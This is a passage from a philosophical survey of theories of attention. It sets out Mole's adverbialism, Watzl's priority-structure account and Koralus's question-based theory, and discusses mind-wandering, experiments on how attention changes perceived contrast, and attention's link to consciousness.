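Levy's point that even careless listening involves attention also applies to observing. Alan White distinguished attending to what you are doing from attending as a spectator, as when a learner watches her instructor drive. Mole thinks these differ only in the task, since the instructor is driving and the learner is learning to drive. Levy replies that people sometimes observe a thing for its own sake, with no further task. Even then, someone who observes inattentively pays some attention, but too little.

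According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mole answers this charge in his 2024 defence of adverbialism. He holds there that adverbialism is a claim about the essence of attention, which helps because some actions can only be done in a certain manner. Sneaking into a room, for example, requires some stealth, but stealth is still a manner, and people can sneak more or less stealthily. Listening might involve attention in the same way.

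This defends the general claim that attention is a manner, but not Mole's account of which manner it is. If all listening takes some attention, then someone who listens while partly thinking about supper is attending. Under the unison condition, they are at best partially attending, in the way a candidate can be partially qualified without being qualified. Levy finds it implausible to deny that partial attention is real attention.

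### Drifting attention

Adverbialists have tended to follow James in treating distraction as the opposite of attention. Watzl thinks that this leaves out a familiar kind of attention. Let E be an event in which your attention drifts, without your meaning it to, towards a sound at the window. He then argues:

1. According to adverbialism, every case of attention is a case of someone doing something attentively.
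2. E is a case of attention.
3. E is not a case of someone doing something attentively.
4. So some cases of attention are not cases of someone doing something attentively.
5. So adverbialism is false.

The argument is valid, so Mole has to reject step 2 or step 3. He could reject step 3 by saying that E is the beginning of an episode of looking towards the window, which is a task even though you didn't choose it. Watzl answers that this doesn't fit his case, in which you are distracted, your mind has wandered, and you aren't listening to the sound attentively at all.

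Mole would more likely reject step 2. In his book he says that if you don't take up the sound into any activity guided by your understanding, it merely distracts you and you don't attend to it. He thinks that if we counted daydreams and distractions as attention, we would lose the contrast we use to understand what attention is. Watzl gives three reasons for keeping step 2. People ordinarily say that their attention drifted or that something caught it. Introspection suggests that the sound stands out in the same way as something you had chosen to listen to. Controlled and uncontrolled attention also have important similarities in the brain. Watzl responds to Mole's point about contrast by noting that daydreaming is selective too, because daydreamers lose track of their surroundings.

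Mole and Watzl disagree about fewer cases than it might seem. When a loud bang makes everyone turn round, Mole can usually say that they are attending, because turning to look is a task. He has trouble only when a sound occupies part of your mind while you do nothing about it. In those cases the ordinary use of "attention" favours Watzl, who concludes that Mole may have explained what it is to do something attentively, but not all of attention.

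### Is distraction a failure of attention or an absence of it?

Mole and Henry suggest in *What is Attention?* that distraction could act like attention without being attention, so a theory of attention might not have to cover it. They compare it to counterfeit money, which has to work like money in some transactions but which a theory of money doesn't have to cover. They admit that this comparison would need a lot more work before it amounted to a theory.

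Henry's own view concedes more. *An Agent of Attention* (2019) argues that attention aims to avoid distraction and can fail in that aim. Henry compares attention to belief, which many philosophers think aims at truth. A false belief is defective but still a belief. Likewise, someone who reaches for a cup while thinking about something else, and shapes their hand wrongly, is still attending, but badly. Their action is attentive to the degree that it is selective, and the clumsy grip results from a defect in their attention. Henry uses the same idea to explain why skilled performers sometimes choke under pressure.

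This view lets an adverbialist accept step 2 of Watzl's argument by giving up Mole's condition and allowing that distracted attention can be an imperfect manner of acting. Mole holds that someone whose relevant resources are in use elsewhere is not attending, whereas Henry holds that they are attending but not achieving what attention is for. Henry's view fits clumsy reaching better than idle drifting, because a person whose mind has wandered may not be doing anything that their attention could guide badly.

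Zachary Irving proposes a theory of that state in *Mind-wandering is unguided attention* (2016). He says that a person's attention is guided if they would feel pulled back if something distracted them from their current focus. Someone working through a tax return feels this pull when they catch themselves thinking about lunch. Someone whose thoughts are drifting from lunch to an old friend to a holiday doesn't feel pulled back to any of them. Irving also tries to explain why mind-wandering seems purposeless even though people's minds often wander to their goals. On his theory, a goal can prompt a thought without keeping the person on it.

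If Irving is right, there is attention without a task, and Mole's theory doesn't cover it. But philosophers disagree about how to define mind-wandering. According to *Mind-Wandering*, a guide to the debate, Watzl defines it as unintentional thought unrelated to one's task, and Thomas Metzinger defines it as thought that a person can't suspend at will. *The Philosophy of Mind-Wandering* defends a definition close to Irving's but worded as "unguided thinking". Mole could agree that minds wander in that sense, since he only needs to deny that the wanderer is attending.

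### Koralus's alternative: attention as answering a question

Koralus agrees with Mole that attention is a manner of performing tasks, but explains that manner differently. On his erotetic (question-based) theory, each task sets a question, and you complete the task by answering it. Looking for a banana, for example, sets the question of where there is a banana. These questions are contents rather than sentences, so animals without language can have them.

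Koralus represents a question as a pair ⟨F, D⟩. D, the domain, is the set of things that an answer could be about, and F is a function that turns each of them into a possible answer. For the question of where there is a banana, D is the set of places, and F turns any place p into the proposition that there is a banana at p. For the task of kicking a ball into a goal, Koralus puts only the goal into D, so the single possible answer is that the ball is in it. The question "Is the ball in the goal?" wouldn't represent this task, because "no" would answer it, but you can't complete the task by missing.

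He also separates attention from focus, which moves from one object to another while attention stays on the task. Someone looking for a red square among red circles and blue squares may focus on a dozen shapes while attending to one search. Focus plays the role that stress plays in speech. If you ask who smokes, "*John* smokes" is a congruent answer and "John *smokes*" isn't, because only the first stresses the kind of thing you asked about. Similarly, what a person registers is a congruent answer to ⟨F, D⟩ if they focus on something in D and register what F requires about it. In the search for a banana, they must focus on a place and register a banana there.

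An agent attends to a task to the extent that she is sensitive to congruent answers, which means recognising them when they occur and not mistaking other things for them. She can attend to a task without succeeding at it. A knight searching for the Fountain of Youth will never find it, but he is distracted if he wouldn't recognise it.

Sensitivity comes in degrees, so this theory handles the proofreader better than Mole's does. She is trying to answer the question of where there is a misprint. The song reduces her attention only to the extent that it makes her worse at recognising a misprint she has registered, or more inclined to see misprints where there are none. The theory also allows for divided attention without switching. A driver on the phone has some sensitivity to what matters for driving and some to what matters for the conversation, and either may or may not reduce the other.

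Commentators in The Brains Blog symposium raised other objections. Wu described someone who is looking around for no reason and looks at one object for seven seconds. This person may be looking attentively but has no goal to monitor. Koralus replied that even staring at a wall has a minimal condition of success, and that someone who doesn't mind their attention moving on is doing a series of brief tasks. Wu thought Mole's account handles such cases more easily, since it requires only that the relevant resources serve the looking. Catherine Stinson asked why monitoring a task should involve representing a question. For Koralus, monitoring means trying to find out whether the task is complete, and a question is the simplest way to represent that aim.

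Felipe De Brigard challenged Koralus on involuntary attention. If you hear a bang behind you while reading, Koralus can say that it captures your focus, and that you may then adopt a new question about what is going on. De Brigard objected that "focus without volition" is just a new name for involuntary attention. Koralus's more interesting suggestion, which he calls tentative, concerns a scholar trying to write while a fly buzzes round the room. The fly keeps drawing the scholar's focus to something that can't answer his question, which frustrates him a little each time. When he can't stand it any longer, he makes finding the fly his task. This plausibly explains how a distraction takes over, but De Brigard was asking about what happens before that. So Koralus repairs Mole's account of partial and divided attention, but leaves the problem of drifting attention largely unsolved.

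### What a candidate for attention must have

To find out whether something meets Mole's condition, we have to establish four things.

1. There is an agent whose activity it is. The agent need not be an individual, and Mole allows that a group acting together could attend without being conscious.
2. The agent is performing a task, guided by its own understanding of what it is doing. A good performance isn't enough to show this, so we have to see how the agent deals with changed wording and altered circumstances.
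3. The task has a background set. We need to know what the agent could use for the task as well as what it is using, and a record of its current activity won't tell us that.
4. Nothing in the background set is doing anything that doesn't serve the task. When an agent can do the task in more than one way, we apply this test to the way it has adopted.

Something that meets the first three conditions but not the fourth is distracted, or partially attentive. Something that fails either of the first two can't be distracted, because it has no task to be distracted from.

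## Watzl's proposal: attention as ordering mental states by priority

Watzl holds that attention is the activity of regulating a priority structure, which is an ordering of a person's current mental states by priority. Regulating the structure can mean moving a state up or down, or keeping the order as it is. He set out this theory in the 2017 book *Structuring Mind* and defended it again in the 2022 paper *What attention is. The priority structure account*. His theory doesn't make attention depend on a task, whereas Mole's covers only people who are performing one, so it has trouble explaining someone whose attention drifts to a sound they do nothing about.

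*Structures of the Mind* compares attention to the layout of a newspaper. Seeing these words, hearing music, worrying about tomorrow and wanting coffee are each like a story in the paper. Attention is their arrangement, with some on the front page and others in small print, and is not itself another story. You could organise what you see around the colour of your window instead of this text, while still seeing both. But a printed page stays as it is, and people keep rearranging what has priority for them, so an editor who redesigns the front page all day is a closer comparison.

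*Who needs a theory of attention?* supports this picture by describing Watzl's friend Jayden only in terms of attention. Jayden attends to what matters morally over anything else, other people's suffering tends to draw her attention, and she finds it fairly easy to ignore insults. This gives readers a rough idea of her life, although Watzl hasn't mentioned any of her beliefs, desires or feelings. He concludes that facts about attention are facts about how a whole mind is organized. But a symptom can also tell us a lot about a person, so the claim that attention is a structure needs a separate argument.

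### Why attention isn't one more mental state

Watzl's main argument starts from two facts that seem to conflict. To attend to something, a person has to see it, hear it, think about it or feel something about it. Yet attending isn't the same as any of these, since people see many things they aren't attending to.

In *Is attention a non-propositional attitude?*, Watzl argues against the view that attending is a way of seeing or thinking, as strolling is a way of walking, because attention can single out part of a thought. Suppose you conclude that Ed wants coffee. If you had been wondering whether Ed wanted coffee or tea, your attention is on the coffee. If you had been wondering who wanted coffee, it is on Ed. The thought is true under the same conditions either way, so Watzl says the difference is in the priority of its parts. When your attention is on Ed, the part of the thought that refers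 to him has priority over the part that attributes wanting coffee to him. On this view, thinking about Ed is part of attending to him, much as moving a racket is part of playing tennis, and attention adds the ordering.

The ordering also explains how something that isn't there can occupy someone's attention. A patient with tinnitus hears a ringing that nothing around them is making. The ringing really does distract them, because the experience of it exists and has a higher priority than they want it to have.

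The coffee example doesn't clearly count against Mole's theory, although Watzl cites it as a related view. Mole can say that finding out who wants coffee is a different task from finding out what Ed wants. Koralus could likewise say that you have answered two different questions. The example works better against someone who treats attending to Ed as just one way of thinking that he wants coffee.

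### The priority relation in symbols

Watzl's basic notion is weak priority, which he models on weak preference in economics. Let *a* and *b* be two of a person's current mental states, or parts of such states.

- Weak priority: *a* ≽ *b* means that *a* has at least as much priority as *b*.
- Strict priority: *a* ≻ *b* means that *a* ≽ *b* but not *b* ≽ *a*.
- Equal priority: *a* ~ *b* means that *a* ≽ *b* and *b* ≽ *a*.

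A priority system is a set of mental states linked by chains of weak priority. In symbols, S is a priority system if, for any *x* and *y* in S, there are states *z*₀, *z*₁, …, *z*ₙ in S, with *z*₀ = *x* and *z*ₙ = *y*, such that at each step *z*ᵢ ≽ *z*ᵢ₊₁ or *z*ᵢ₊₁ ≽ *z*ᵢ. The definition has to allow steps in either direction, because if it required *z*ᵢ ≽ *z*ᵢ₊₁ at every step and priority were transitive, every state in a system would have the same priority as every other.

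Watzl (2014), in *Attentional Organization and the Unity of Consciousness*, listed the formal properties of an earlier version of the relation, which holds between conscious experiences. There he writes *e*₁P*e*₂ when *e*₁ is peripheral to *e*₂, so P runs in the opposite direction to strict priority. He says that P is plausibly

- irreflexive, so no experience is peripheral to itself,
- antisymmetric, so two different experiences are never peripheral to each other, and
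- transitive, so if *e*₁P*e*₂ and *e*₂P*e*₃ then *e*₁P*e*₃, "though the last can be doubted".

In Watzl's 2014 account, experiences belong to one system only if chains of P link them. If nothing in someone's mind were peripheral to anything else, there would be no such chains, and each experience would be a separate system. The later notion of weak priority also links states of equal priority, so a mind whose attention is perfectly even can still form a single system.

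According to Silins's review of *Structuring Mind* (2017), Watzl allows that priority may not be transitive. Watzl's example is someone who prioritises work over friends, friends over workouts, and workouts over work. No set of numbers can represent that order, because work would need both a higher and a lower number than workouts. So if such cases are possible, priority can't be a quantity that each state has by itself, the way each object has a temperature. Silins doubts that Watzl can rely on the example, because it uses "prioritise" in its ordinary sense. It does sound more like how someone plans their week than how three mental states are ordered at one moment.

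Watzl also argues directly that priority is relative. He says you can stack your books by importance without first giving each one a score. He adds that the brain seems to work this way, because competition between groups of neurons depends on how strongly each responds relative to the others. The book example is weak support, since scoring each book would also produce an order, and many computer programs sort things by score. The evidence from the brain is better, but a mind that worked differently might still use scores.

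Watzl admits that a purely relative account has the odd consequence that someone who slowly nods off in front of a murder mystery could be attending to it as much as ever, as long as nothing else takes priority over it. He answers that intuitions about such cases vary with people's theories, and he suggests other ways of describing them. Silins replies that he is reporting what nodding off is like, and that his attention decreases, as most people who have experienced it would probably agree.

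### Four mental states in a café

Suppose a woman in a café is hearing a friend talk (F), worrying about tomorrow (Y), wanting another coffee (C) and seeing the window (W). These four states could have several different orders of priority.

| Ordering | In symbols | What is happening |
|---|---|---|
| Single-peaked | F ≻ Y ≻ C ≻ W | She is following her friend's story, and everything else is in the background. |
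| Flat | F ~ Y ~ C ~ W | She is taking in the whole situation, and nothing stands out. |
| Two-peaked | F ≻ C, F ≻ W, Y ≻ C, Y ≻ W, C ~ W | The story and the worry both stand out, while the coffee and the window are in the background. |

*Structures of the Mind* calls the first kind of ordering spiky. Its example of the flat kind is someone taking in their surroundings on a pleasant holiday. A person on the alert in a rough neighbourhood may not be looking at anything in particular either, but their ordering isn't flat, because their fear organises everything else they perceive.

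The symbols show which state has more priority but not how much more. In *The Ethics of Attention*, Watzl says we probably can't define what it would be for one thing to get twice as much attention as another. In a large enough structure, we can still roughly tell a big gap from a small one by counting the items that come, or could come, in between.

He also distinguishes the states in the ordering from the things a person attends to. The woman attends to her friend because hearing him has high priority, but states and objects don't always match one to one. Someone who both watches and listens to rustling leaves attends to one thing through two states. A headache can occupy a person's attention even if it isn't about anything. And if a person attends to a rival with love instead of hate, the rival is the same but a different emotion has priority.

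### Whose states they are, and why the background matters

Psychologists use "priority" differently. *Terms of debate*, a set of agreed definitions for research on visual distraction, defines attentional priority as how likely people are to attend to one thing in view rather than the others. On a map of the visual field, it is the strength of activation at one location relative to others. Such a map can rank the window above the cup, but it can't rank a friend's voice above a worry. Watzl's relation can, because it holds between states of the whole person.

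Fortney reports that Watzl insists on subject-level states partly because the brain processes behind attention are too diverse for anyone to say what attention consists in at the level of the brain. Watzl gives another reason, based on how we judge people. Suppose someone reading job applications barely looks at the strong parts of some candidates' CVs because of an unconscious prejudice. We may criticise the reader, but it would make little sense to criticise a mechanism in their visual system. Brain processes make seeing and attending possible, but the reader is the one who sees and attends.

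Watzl is also inclined to think that a state is the subject's own, and not just a subsystem's, partly because it belongs to a single net of priority relations. This may be true of people, but applying it to anything unfamiliar could make our reasoning circular. We would be using the priority structure to find out whether the states were the subject's own, but we would need to know that already to call their order a priority structure. Since Watzl says "in part", other evidence could break the circle, but we would need to know what that evidence was.

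States low in the ordering are still part of it. Watzl contrasts this with filtering, which lets some information through and discards the rest. Aaron Henry asked him in what sense the back page of the newspaper is as important as the front. Watzl replied that the back page is usually less important to the person, but it is as important for attention because a foreground exists only relative to a background. The woman in the café may hardly care about the window, but hearing her friend can have priority only over other mental states, such as seeing the window.

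The background can also affect what is in focus. Watzl takes this idea from the philosopher Aron Gurwitsch, who described how a "thematic field" gives significance to the thing someone is attending to. For example, a friend's remark about money may sound different to someone with a faint worry about the rent. If she has forgotten the rent, the worry is absent from her ordering rather than at the bottom of it.

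### Split attention and separate systems

A two-peaked ordering is one way for attention to be split. Watzl thinks this happens when people track several moving objects at once. He says the peaks are connected only because other states have less priority than both. Taken literally, this means the woman's hearing and her worry needn't be ranked against each other, even as equals. They can be connected through her wanting coffee, which has less priority than either (F ≻ C and Y ≻ C). Watzl doesn't expect the peaks to interfere with each other, because the same background supports both. That is plausible for moving dots, but worrying tends to make it harder to follow a story.

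Suppose instead that F ≻ W and Y ≻ C, and that no chain connects the two pairs. The woman would have two disjoint systems, and neither would determine how her friend's voice ranked against her worry. Watzl thinks that an organism or other system could in principle be like this, but that it would be a serious drawback, because attention is supposed to integrate the parts of a mind. He sees no evidence that this happens. Researchers sometimes speak of separate attention systems for different senses, hemispheres or tasks, but he points out that these usually communicate in at least some tasks.

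People can also switch quickly between two things, giving only one top priority at any moment. This could easily look like split attention to an observer.

### Being caught and taking control

In *Earthworms, Google servers, and an important kind of freedom*, Watzl describes two forces that shape the ordering. One of them, salience, is passive. If your phone beeps in a cinema, hearing it may move to the top of your ordering although you never decided to listen. Watzl thinks that your experience of something salient has a content like that of a command to give it priority. Silins asks what happens when someone perceives the beep but it fails to attract their attention. Watzl could answer that people don't obey every command. *The Ethics of Attention* treats salience as a matter of degree, so a stronger command or the person's own purposes could override a weak one.

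The active force is executive control, the influence of a person's deliberation, judgements, intentions and desires. *Self-control, attention, and how to live without special motivational powers* uses executive control to solve a puzzle about self-control. Christina passes a pastry shop on her way home. She believes she should go for the run she had planned, but she would rather have a cookie. If people always choose what they prefer, self-control seems impossible for her, and if she doesn't prefer the cookie, she doesn't need self-control.

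Watzl's solution is that preferences lead to actions through attention. Christina's preference for the cookie over the run makes her dwell on how good the cookie looks. But she can keep that preference and also prefer not to dwell on how good it looks. If she acts on this second preference and turns her attention elsewhere, her preference for the cookie no longer leads her to eat it.

Watzl cites a 2010 study by Krajbich, Armel and Rangel, in which the time people spent looking at each of two images largely predicted which one they chose. A large effect remained after the researchers controlled for how much people liked the images. This supports a link between attention and choice, but evidence about where people looked doesn't show whether they order all their mental states by priority.

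Watzl calls attending an activity even when something captures your attention. By an activity he means a process that the subject guides, though not necessarily on purpose. A child's growth is a process but not an activity, because the child doesn't guide it. When a phone beeps, your hearing it redirects your attention, and hearing is a state of yours, not just of a mechanism in your ear. Watzl compares this to swimming in a strong current, where you are doing something but may not end up where you want to be. He also holds that people regulate their priorities all the time, so the beep diverts an activity that was already under way.

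Silins isn't convinced. He suggests that having our attention grabbed by a bang may be less like tapping a foot absent-mindedly and more like having our limbs moved for us. Watzl can't answer this just by showing that the cause is a state of the whole person. Embarrassment is such a state and makes people blush, but blushing isn't something they do. Watzl also has to show that the attention is guided. Once the bang has made someone listen, he can say that what they hear keeps guiding their attention, but it is harder to show that they are guiding anything in the first instant.

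### Earthworms, bees and Google's servers

Theories of attention based on the brain's limited capacity, such as Broadbent's, are among the most influential, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On these theories, attention protects the brain from too much information. Watzl thinks this gets the function of attention wrong. He borrows the psychologist Gary Lupyan's argument that if humans, with their large memories, need attention to cope with information, an earthworm should need far more of it.

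Watzl believes that earthworms have no attention, and that its simplest form probably first appears in insects. An earthworm therefore reacts to the same stimulus in the same way every time. A bumblebee is more flexible. It discriminates the colour of a flower more finely when it expects a lot of nectar for choosing correctly, and less finely when a spider is nearby. According to Watzl, the function of attention is to provide this flexibility. It lets an animal combine information about the world with its needs as they change from moment to moment, without changing what it believes or wants.

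The earthworm argument isn't decisive by itself. How much protection from overload an animal needs depends on how much information reaches it as well as on how much it can process, and an earthworm's senses deliver much less than ours do. The bee is a better example because it shows a benefit of attention unrelated to overload.

Watzl then asks what would happen if our capacities were much larger, for example if 90 per cent of the cortex could be active at once instead of 10 per cent, if working memory could hold 400 items instead of about four, or if a mind had the processing power of all Google's servers. He thinks such a mind would need more attention, because information is useless unless someone organises it, and there would be more to organise. If attention were only protection against overload, the mind would need less. It would have to separate what matters now from what can wait,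 and keep the rest within reach, since the spider may suddenly start crawling towards the bee. He also suggests that a small working memory is useful, because it limits how much can have top priority at once.

So large capacity doesn't remove the need for attention, as Wu also concluded from his example of the two balls. Watzl also claims that the need grows with capacity, which is less certain. A library catalogue helps people find one book among millions without ranking the books by what matters at the moment, so a large mind might be able to organise much of its information in other ways. A creature can also need attention without having it. On Watzl's account, an earthworm has no attention, although it could behave more flexibly if it did.

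### An undefined relation

Watzl doesn't define priority. He expects any definition to be circular or face counterexamples, and he points out that we manage without definitions of knowledge and perception. Silins doubts that we can do the same with priority, because Watzl uses the word in a technical sense. Someone who tidies their desk to avoid an important job gives the tidying priority in Watzl's sense, but we wouldn't ordinarily say that they were prioritising it. So we can't work out what he means from our ordinary understanding of the word.

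If "priority" just meant "getting more attention", the theory would be empty. Watzl says that we understand priority through experience, in which some parts of our minds are central and others peripheral. This could be developed by saying that "priority" refers to whatever relation underlies that difference, just as people could refer to gold before anyone knew its chemistry. Watzl allows that the same relation may also hold between unconscious states, and he leaves room for a deeper account of what gives a state priority.

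This gives the word a meaning, but it doesn't tell us what to look for in a creature whose experience we can't share. We have to rely on what priority does instead. In people, priority affects which mental states guide behaviour, and it can change while the states keep their content.

A similar difficulty arises over what the relation orders. In the example of Ed and the coffee, Watzl says that the relevant parts of the thought are just the aspects that can affect attention. If so, nobody can list the parts first and then look for an ordering among them.

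### Even attention and no attention

The philosopher Tom McClelland asked Watzl about someone who spreads their attention completely evenly, which might seem to leave no structure because nothing is central or peripheral. Watzl replied that the structure remains, just as a person who finds all options equally good still has preferences, unlike a creature with no psychological states. He added that someone whose attention is diffuse may be aware that something could have been more central.

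In a flat ordering, F ≽ W and W ≽ F both hold, and without an ordering neither does. To detect this difference in preferences, we can make one option slightly better. Someone who was indifferent between tea and coffee may choose the coffee if we add a biscuit, while a creature without preferences won't treat the biscuit as a reason to choose. A similar test for attention would be to make a small change, such as having the friend say the woman's name, and see whether one state gains priority over the other. Observing her at a single moment may not be enough to tell us whether her ordering is flat or absent.

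Deliberate effort is another clue. *Virtuous Collective Attention* applies Watzl's account to people who deliberately attend to a scene without having any specific aspect of it in mind. Their priority ordering may not be perfectly flat, but they are regulating it, which a creature without priorities couldn't do.

### Sniffing, looking and the body

Watzl thinks that perceiving is partly active because people attend to what they perceive, and that attending is a mental activity. He accepts that attending often involves the body, as when people sniff something or move their eyes, but denies that it has to, since you can listen to a friend without moving. Bruineberg and Stone (2024), in *Structuring embodied minds*, object that this leaves open what the body contributes when it is involved. Bodily movement could still be part of attending when it occurs, just as cardamom is part of a cake made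 with it even though cakes don't need cardamom.

They compare two accounts of attentive sniffing. On the Conjunction Account, you perform a bodily action, inhaling sharply, and a separate mental action, giving the smell priority. On the Constitution Account, which they prefer, you perform a single action, and inhaling is part of attending. They argue that sniffing a glass of brandy feels like doing one thing. They also argue that if the actions were separate, the sniff would contribute nothing to what makes smelling active, although Watzl wants to explain why such cases seem active.

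Bruineberg and Stone argue that sniffing and attending to a smell may be one action when they occur together, even though each can occur alone. People with colds sniff without attending to any smell, and people can attend without moving. Bruineberg and Stone use an example from the philosopher Matthew Soteriou. Talking and thinking can each occur without the other, but someone who does a sum out loud may still be performing just one action.

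Watzl defines looking at an object as regulating a priority system so that the state of pointing your eyes at it has top priority. The ordering can therefore include a bodily state. Bruineberg and Stone think he should also accept that the regulating can be bodily.

Bruineberg and Stone also question whether the body is uninvolved when attention shifts without visible movement. In the psychologist Michael Posner's experiments, people kept their eyes on a fixed point while a cue directed their attention to one side, and they responded faster to things that appeared there. Watzl takes such cases to show that attention can shift without the body moving. Bruineberg and Stone point out that Posner required only that people attend somewhere other than where their eyes were fixed, which doesn't rule out all movement. They cite research on tiny eye movements called microsaccades, and theories that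 shifting visual attention involves preparing to move the eyes.

Watzl could accept the argument about sniffing and keep the priority structure by saying that people sometimes regulate their priorities partly with their bodies. The argument about covert attention threatens more of what he says about human perception. But even if both arguments succeed, they concern perceptual attention in animals with bodies. Bruineberg and Stone don't argue that attention requires a body. Someone doing a sum in their head in the dark is a harder case for them than someone smelling brandy.

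### What to look for on Watzl's account

Watzl doesn't require a task, a shortage of capacity or a single focus. A candidate for attention has to have the following.

1. Several current mental states that belong to the candidate as a whole. States of its subsystems don't count, and neither does stored information that isn't playing any part in its mental life at the time.
2. An ordering of those states by relative priority. Chains of weak priority should link them into one system, since disjoint systems would lack the integration that attention is supposed to provide.
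3. The ability to reorder the states without changing what they represent. If the candidate can give one thing more priority only by perceiving it differently or forming a new belief, we haven't found a priority structure.
4. Continuing regulation of the ordering by the candidate. Both salience and executive control must be able to shape it, and they must do so through states of the candidate itself.
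5. A role for the ordering in flexible behaviour. The candidate should be able to respond differently to the same stimulus as its needs and circumstances change, with low-priority states still available to move up. It needn't use the ordering all the time, and Watzl gives the example of someone quietly meditating on an object.

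## Does ordering by priority require conscious experience?

The second half of Watzl's theory is about what attending is like for the person who does it. Watzl thinks that a conscious mind must have attention, but he doesn't think that only conscious states can have priority over one another. People can easily mistake the first claim for the second. If the second were true, we would have to find out whether a machine is conscious before we could ask whether it attends.

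### Centre and periphery

Suppose you have an itch while a jazz record is playing. If you attend to the itch, it is central in your experience and the music is peripheral. If you then attend to the saxophone, it becomes central, although you still feel the itch. Moods and thoughts can also be central or peripheral, so being central doesn't depend on where something is in your field of view.

Watzl defines the positions using his relation P, "is peripheral to".

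- *e* is at a centre if there is no other experience *x* such that *e*P*x*.
- *e* is at a fringe if there is no other experience *x* such that *x*P*e*.
- *e* lies within the field if there are experiences *x* and *y* such that *x*P*e* and *e*P*y*.

If you are listening to a saxophone, hearing a piano may be peripheral to hearing the saxophone, and feeling an itch may be peripheral to both. The saxophone is then at the centre, the piano is within the field and the itch is at the fringe.

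Watzl rejects the view, which many philosophers would accept, that these differences come down to how things appear. On that view, the saxophone might just sound a little louder when you attend to it. His argument against it starts from an experiment on vision.

### How much attention changes what people see

In the nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz and William James thought that attending to something makes the sensation of it more intense, but Gustav Fechner disagreed. Carrasco, Ling and Read (2004) tested the idea on contrast, the difference between the light and dark parts of a pattern. Thirteen newcomers and three members of the laboratory took part in each of the two main experiments.

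Participants kept their eyes on a point in the middle of a screen. A black dot flashed for 67 milliseconds, either at that point or just above where one of two striped patches was about to appear. After 53 milliseconds, the patches appeared for 40 milliseconds, one on each side of the point. A dot at the side drew participants' attention there, and the patches disappeared before anyone could move their eyes to them. The dot's position did not indicate which patch had more contrast, and the experimenters told participants this.

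People reported which way the stripes tilted on whichever patch looked higher in contrast. The wording made the tilt seem important, but the experimenters mainly wanted to know which patch people chose. One patch kept the same contrast throughout, while the other's contrast varied. The experimenters inferred that the two looked equal when people chose each half the time.

When the dot flashed in the middle, the patches looked equal if they were equal. When it flashed beside a patch, that patch looked higher in contrast than it was. These are the results for the finer stripes:

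| Actual contrast of the patch beside the dot | Contrast it appeared to have |
|---|---|
| 3.5% | 6% |
| 6% | 8.5% |
| 16% | 22% |
| 22% | 28% |

People might have preferred the side with the dot. To check, the experimenters lengthened the time between the dot and the patches to half a second, and the effect disappeared. The kind of attention that a sudden flash attracts fades within about a quarter of a second, whereas a preference for one side should last longer. In another check, ten people had to say which patch looked *lower* in contrast, and they chose the one beside the dot less often.

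Prinzmetal, Long and Leonhardt got the same basic result but attributed it to guessing. They argue that when a patch is almost too faint to see, a dot makes people believe that something appeared beside it. The dot had the same effect when it came after the patches, and it influenced people's answers even when there was no patch. Unlike Carrasco and colleagues, they found no effect at higher contrasts.

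Watzl mentions that the finding is controversial, but his view doesn't depend on it. If attention doesn't change apparent contrast, people who want to explain what attending is like by how things appear have one less change to appeal to.

### Why attending isn't just a change in appearances

Watzl (2017) gives two arguments in *How attention shapes consciousness*. One is that the effects of attention on appearances don't match what attending is like. The effects are small, but people easily notice that they are focusing on something. The effects are also varied. Besides contrast, attention can alter how saturated a colour looks, how large something looks and how fast it seems to move. It helps people see fine detail but makes them worse at telling apart events close together in time. Yet focusing on a sound feels much like focusing on a colour.

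Watzl overstates how small the effects are. He calls the change from 22% to 28% a boost of about six percent, but it is six percentage points, an increase of more than a quarter. Carrasco and colleagues say the change they found at low contrast could take people from near-chance to near-perfect performance in some tasks. The variety of the effects is better evidence for his view than their size. An opponent could look for something the effects share, and Silins mentions the idea that attention makes the properties we perceive more determinate, as when we see a scarf as crimson and not just red. But that fits poorly with the finding that attention makes people worse at judging timing.

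Watzl's other argument is that we can reproduce any effect of attention on appearances without the attention. If attending to a patch makes its contrast look higher, we can replace it with a patch that really has that contrast. If attending to the saxophone makes it sound louder, we can turn up its microphone while you listen to the piano. The saxophone sounds just as loud as it did when you attended to it, but hearing it that loudly while listening to the piano isn't like listening to the saxophone. So what attending is like must include more than how things appear.

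Silins objects that people may be able to perceive some fine details only by attending to them. If so, we can't always reproduce the appearances without the attention, and Watzl may be assuming what he needs to prove. But one case where we can reproduce them would be enough to refute Watzl's opponents, who hold that any difference in attention involves a difference in appearances. They would have to say that attending always reveals some detail that people couldn't perceive otherwise, which is hard to believe about listening to one loud, steady note.

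Watzl thinks that conscious thought has a centre and a periphery too. For example, thinking that you will walk to the café when you usually cycle there differs from thinking it when you had planned to walk to the bank. Fortney (2018), in *The Centre and Periphery of Conscious Thought*, finds that introspection gives divided results on this question. This is a problem for Watzl because he claims that all consciousness has this structure.

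### The perspective argument

According to Watzl, a mind without this structure would have no perspective on the world, and so would not be conscious. He argues as follows, using "qualitative states" for states such as feeling an itch or hearing a trumpet:

1. To have conscious experience is to have a perspective, or point of view.
2. To have a perspective is for one's qualitative states to have a foreground and a background.
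3. For them to have a foreground and a background is for attention to organise them.
4. For attention to organise them is for them to form an attention system, in which chains of P connect them all.
5. So to have conscious experience is for one's qualitative states to form an attention system.

Watzl supports step 1 with Thomas Nagel's remark that nothing would be left of what it is like to be a bat if we took away the bat's viewpoint. For step 3, he argues that the only other kind of foreground and background is spatial, and that moods and many thoughts aren't arranged in space.

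Watzl regards step 2 as the most controversial. A rival view is that having a perspective means things appear to you in a certain way, as a coin looks elliptical from an angle. He replies that the elliptical look seems to belong to the coin in those conditions, while what you attend to is your own contribution. The rival view also doesn't explain why each person has a single perspective with a boundary. He adds that a completely undifferentiated experience seems impossible, which may be why we find it hard to imagine that a simple light detector is conscious.

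Step 2 still relies heavily on a metaphor from drawing. Watzl says that separating near from far gives a drawing its perspective. But a photograph of a blank wall, taken straight on, shows the wall from somewhere although it has almost no foreground or background. It might be a view because someone took it from a particular place. If so, a mind could have a point of view without a centre and a periphery.

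In *Consciousness is something you do* (2017), Watzl argues for the same conclusion with less reliance on the metaphor. He says consciousness has three features that would be surprising to find together by chance. A person's experiences at any one time form a single whole, that whole can't merge with anyone else's, and the person can know about it from the inside. If attending joins experiences together, that explains the first two features. It also explains the third, because people know what they are doing when they direct their attention, much as they know they are moving a finger.

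McClelland asked whether experiences might have to belong together before any could have priority over the others. Watzl accepts that this is possible, but prefers his own view because it explains all three features at once. That is a reason to take his view seriously, but the features could have separate explanations.

### The absorbed expert

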